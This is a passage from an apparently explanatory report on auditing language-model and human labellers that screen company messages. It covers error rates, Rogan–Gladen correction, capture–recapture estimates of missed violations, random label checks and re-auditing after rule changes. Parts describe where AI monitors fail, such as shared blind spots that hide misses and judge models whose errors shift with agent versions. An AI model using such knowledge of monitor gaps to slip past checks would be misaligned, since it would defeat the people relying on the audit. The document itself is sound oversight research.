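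| Labeller | Recall, policy A | False-alarm rate, policy A | Recall, policy B | False-alarm rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |

The majority vote of the three models had higher recall and a lower false-alarm rate than the models' average on both policies, though Gemini by itself had higher recall than the vote on both. The majority vote of three people did better than a single reviewer on both measures, so one person's labels are an imperfect standard for judging a model.

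Rare violations make the labeller's false alarms especially important. Suppose a company has a model audit all 7,680 cleared messages in the blind-spot example, and the model catches 90 percent of violations with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. It would report about 56 violations, of which 38 would be false alarms. If *m* is the reported rate, *r* the model's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for this:

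true rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This gives the right answer of 20 violations, but only if the company knows *f* precisely. If it believed *f* was 0.4 percent, it would estimate 29 violations, and if it believed *f* was 0.6 percent, it would estimate 11. Dobi and colleagues therefore spend most of their validation effort on clean items.

Recall is the harder problem when a model audits messages that all five agents cleared. A model that catches 90 percent of all violations may catch none of the ones the agents missed, particularly if it can't read scans either. The company should have people audit these messages, or measure the model's recall on violations that people have found among them.

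### Estimating misses from the overlap between two agents

Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, needs no audit of cleared messages. Suppose one agent flags 60 real violations, another flags 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second agent caught 40 of the 60 violations that the first one found, or two thirds. If it also catches two thirds of all violations, its 50 must be two thirds of the total:

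estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together, the two agents found 70 different violations and missed an estimated five. The mathematician George Pólya proposed this formula in 1975 for errors found by two proofreaders, as Klazar (2025) explains in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

The formula assumes that the agents' misses are independent. In the example without a blind spot, two agents each catch 70 of 100 violations and share 49, so the formula gives 70 × 70 / 49, or 100. With the blind spot, they still catch 70 each but share about 61, and the estimate falls to 80. It omits the 20 violations in scans because neither agent can find them. Any tendency to miss the same violations increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, while agents that specialize in different kinds of violation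 overlap less and make the estimate too high.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how badly shared failures can affect the result. Two logs of AI agents' actions lost records in the same outages. An estimate based on these logs had a 95 percent interval that contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 test runs. It was too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of roughly 330. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, and the intervals were narrow. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, showing what the actions had changed or sent, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the runs. (Another 23 planned runs had technical problems. If they count as failures, the success rate is 90 percent.)

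A company should likewise compare the agents with a source that misses violations for different reasons than they do, such as customer complaints or a program that searches outgoing files for known telephone numbers. Comparing two language models would mostly measure the violations that both can detect.

False flags also distort the estimate. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, misread genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. These add to the count but not to the overlap, so the estimated population rises. Similarly, adding ten false flags to the first agent's list would raise the estimate from 75 violations to 70 × 50 / 40, or about 88. Officers therefore have to confirm the flags first, including those that only one agent raised. If they confirmed only messages that both agents had flagged, each list would contain the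 same 40 violations, and the estimate would be 40.

### Random checks and disputed labels

Some software already randomly checks labels that seem reliable. Transect, a package for analysing long records of agents' work, uses language models to label what each sub-agent was asked to do. A second review covers labels with confidence or agreement below 0.6 (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). By default, each remaining sub-agent label also has a 5 percent chance of being checked.

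The number of checks matters more than the percentage checked. Checking 5 percent of 7,660 cleared messages means checking 383, which could put an upper bound of about 0.8 percent on the violation rate. But in a run with 79 sub-agents, like the one in the Transect case study, 5 percent is about four labels, and the error rate could still be as high as 53 percent even if all four are correct.

Transect's check is also weaker than an independent audit because the reviewing model receives the earlier answer and, by default, is the first model the user configured as a judge. The check is not available for panels of different models. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that they have not shown the default settings to be the best. In the message check, an officer should audit a cleared message without seeing the five verdicts.

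Even careful auditors may disagree about what counts as a violation. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings in software engineering. In one, six people rated each of 400 descriptions of code changes on a five-point scale. Their ratings differed by at least two points on 45 to 50 percent of the descriptions, depending on the criterion.

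Combining such ratings into one "correct" label can make a model look better than people. In a study by He et al., GPT-4-turbo agreed with the combined label on the most disputed code summaries far more than the human raters agreed with one another. But a human rater put in the model's place had a similar advantage, so the result came largely from how the researchers had selected the cases. He et al. recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement and keeping human review for disputed cases. Their raters included volunteers and students, and policy experts may agree with one another more often.

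An audit can report its estimate as a range when some cases are disputed. Suppose two officers check 300 cleared messages, agree on one violation and disagree about three other messages. The estimate is between 26 and 102 misses, depending on how the policy's owner resolves the three disputes. Using only one officer's labels would hide this uncertainty. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model's error rates, if measured against those labels, would describe its agreement with that officer rather than its accuracy.

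### Changing the rules after an audit

If the audit finds violations that no agent flagged, a lower vote threshold won't help, so the company should give the agents the missing information or send messages of that kind to a person. Under the costs used earlier, a review is worthwhile if a message has more than a 0.5 percent chance of breaking the policy. In the blind-spot example, that chance is 3.6 percent for cleared messages with scans. Reviewing all 500 of these messages would cost 2,500 and prevent 18,000 in harm, so officers should check them until the agents can read scans. The chance is only 0.03 percent for the other cleared messages, so the company should keep releasing them.

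An audit should also be large enough to test the 0.5 percent limit. A clean sample of 600 can show that releasing unanimous clears is the cheaper choice, but a clean sample of 300 can't, because it still allows a violation rate of 1 percent.

Messages with one flag need their own random audit, because the cost rule releases about 2,000 of them without a review. If clearly more than 0.5 percent of the audited messages are violations, the company should lower the review threshold from two flags to one. It could limit this change to the agent whose lone flags are usually right, such as the one that searches the register. If the rate among messages with two flags falls below 0.5 percent, officers can stop reviewing those.

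A company that checks its results every week will eventually see an alarming number by chance. If the weekly samples are independent, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one of 52 ordinary 95 percent intervals will miss the true rate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value, however often somebody looks. When measured prevalence jumps at Pinterest, the system labels the same sample again, and experts check the items that most influenced the result before anyone treats the change as real.

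Audit results also go out of date. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that a judge model's errors depended on which version of an agent it assessed. After replacing a model, changing its instructions or revising the policy, the company should start a new count of audited messages instead of adding to the old one. It should keep sampling messages at random under every new rule, with a known chance of selection for each message, so that it can compare the number of misses before and after.
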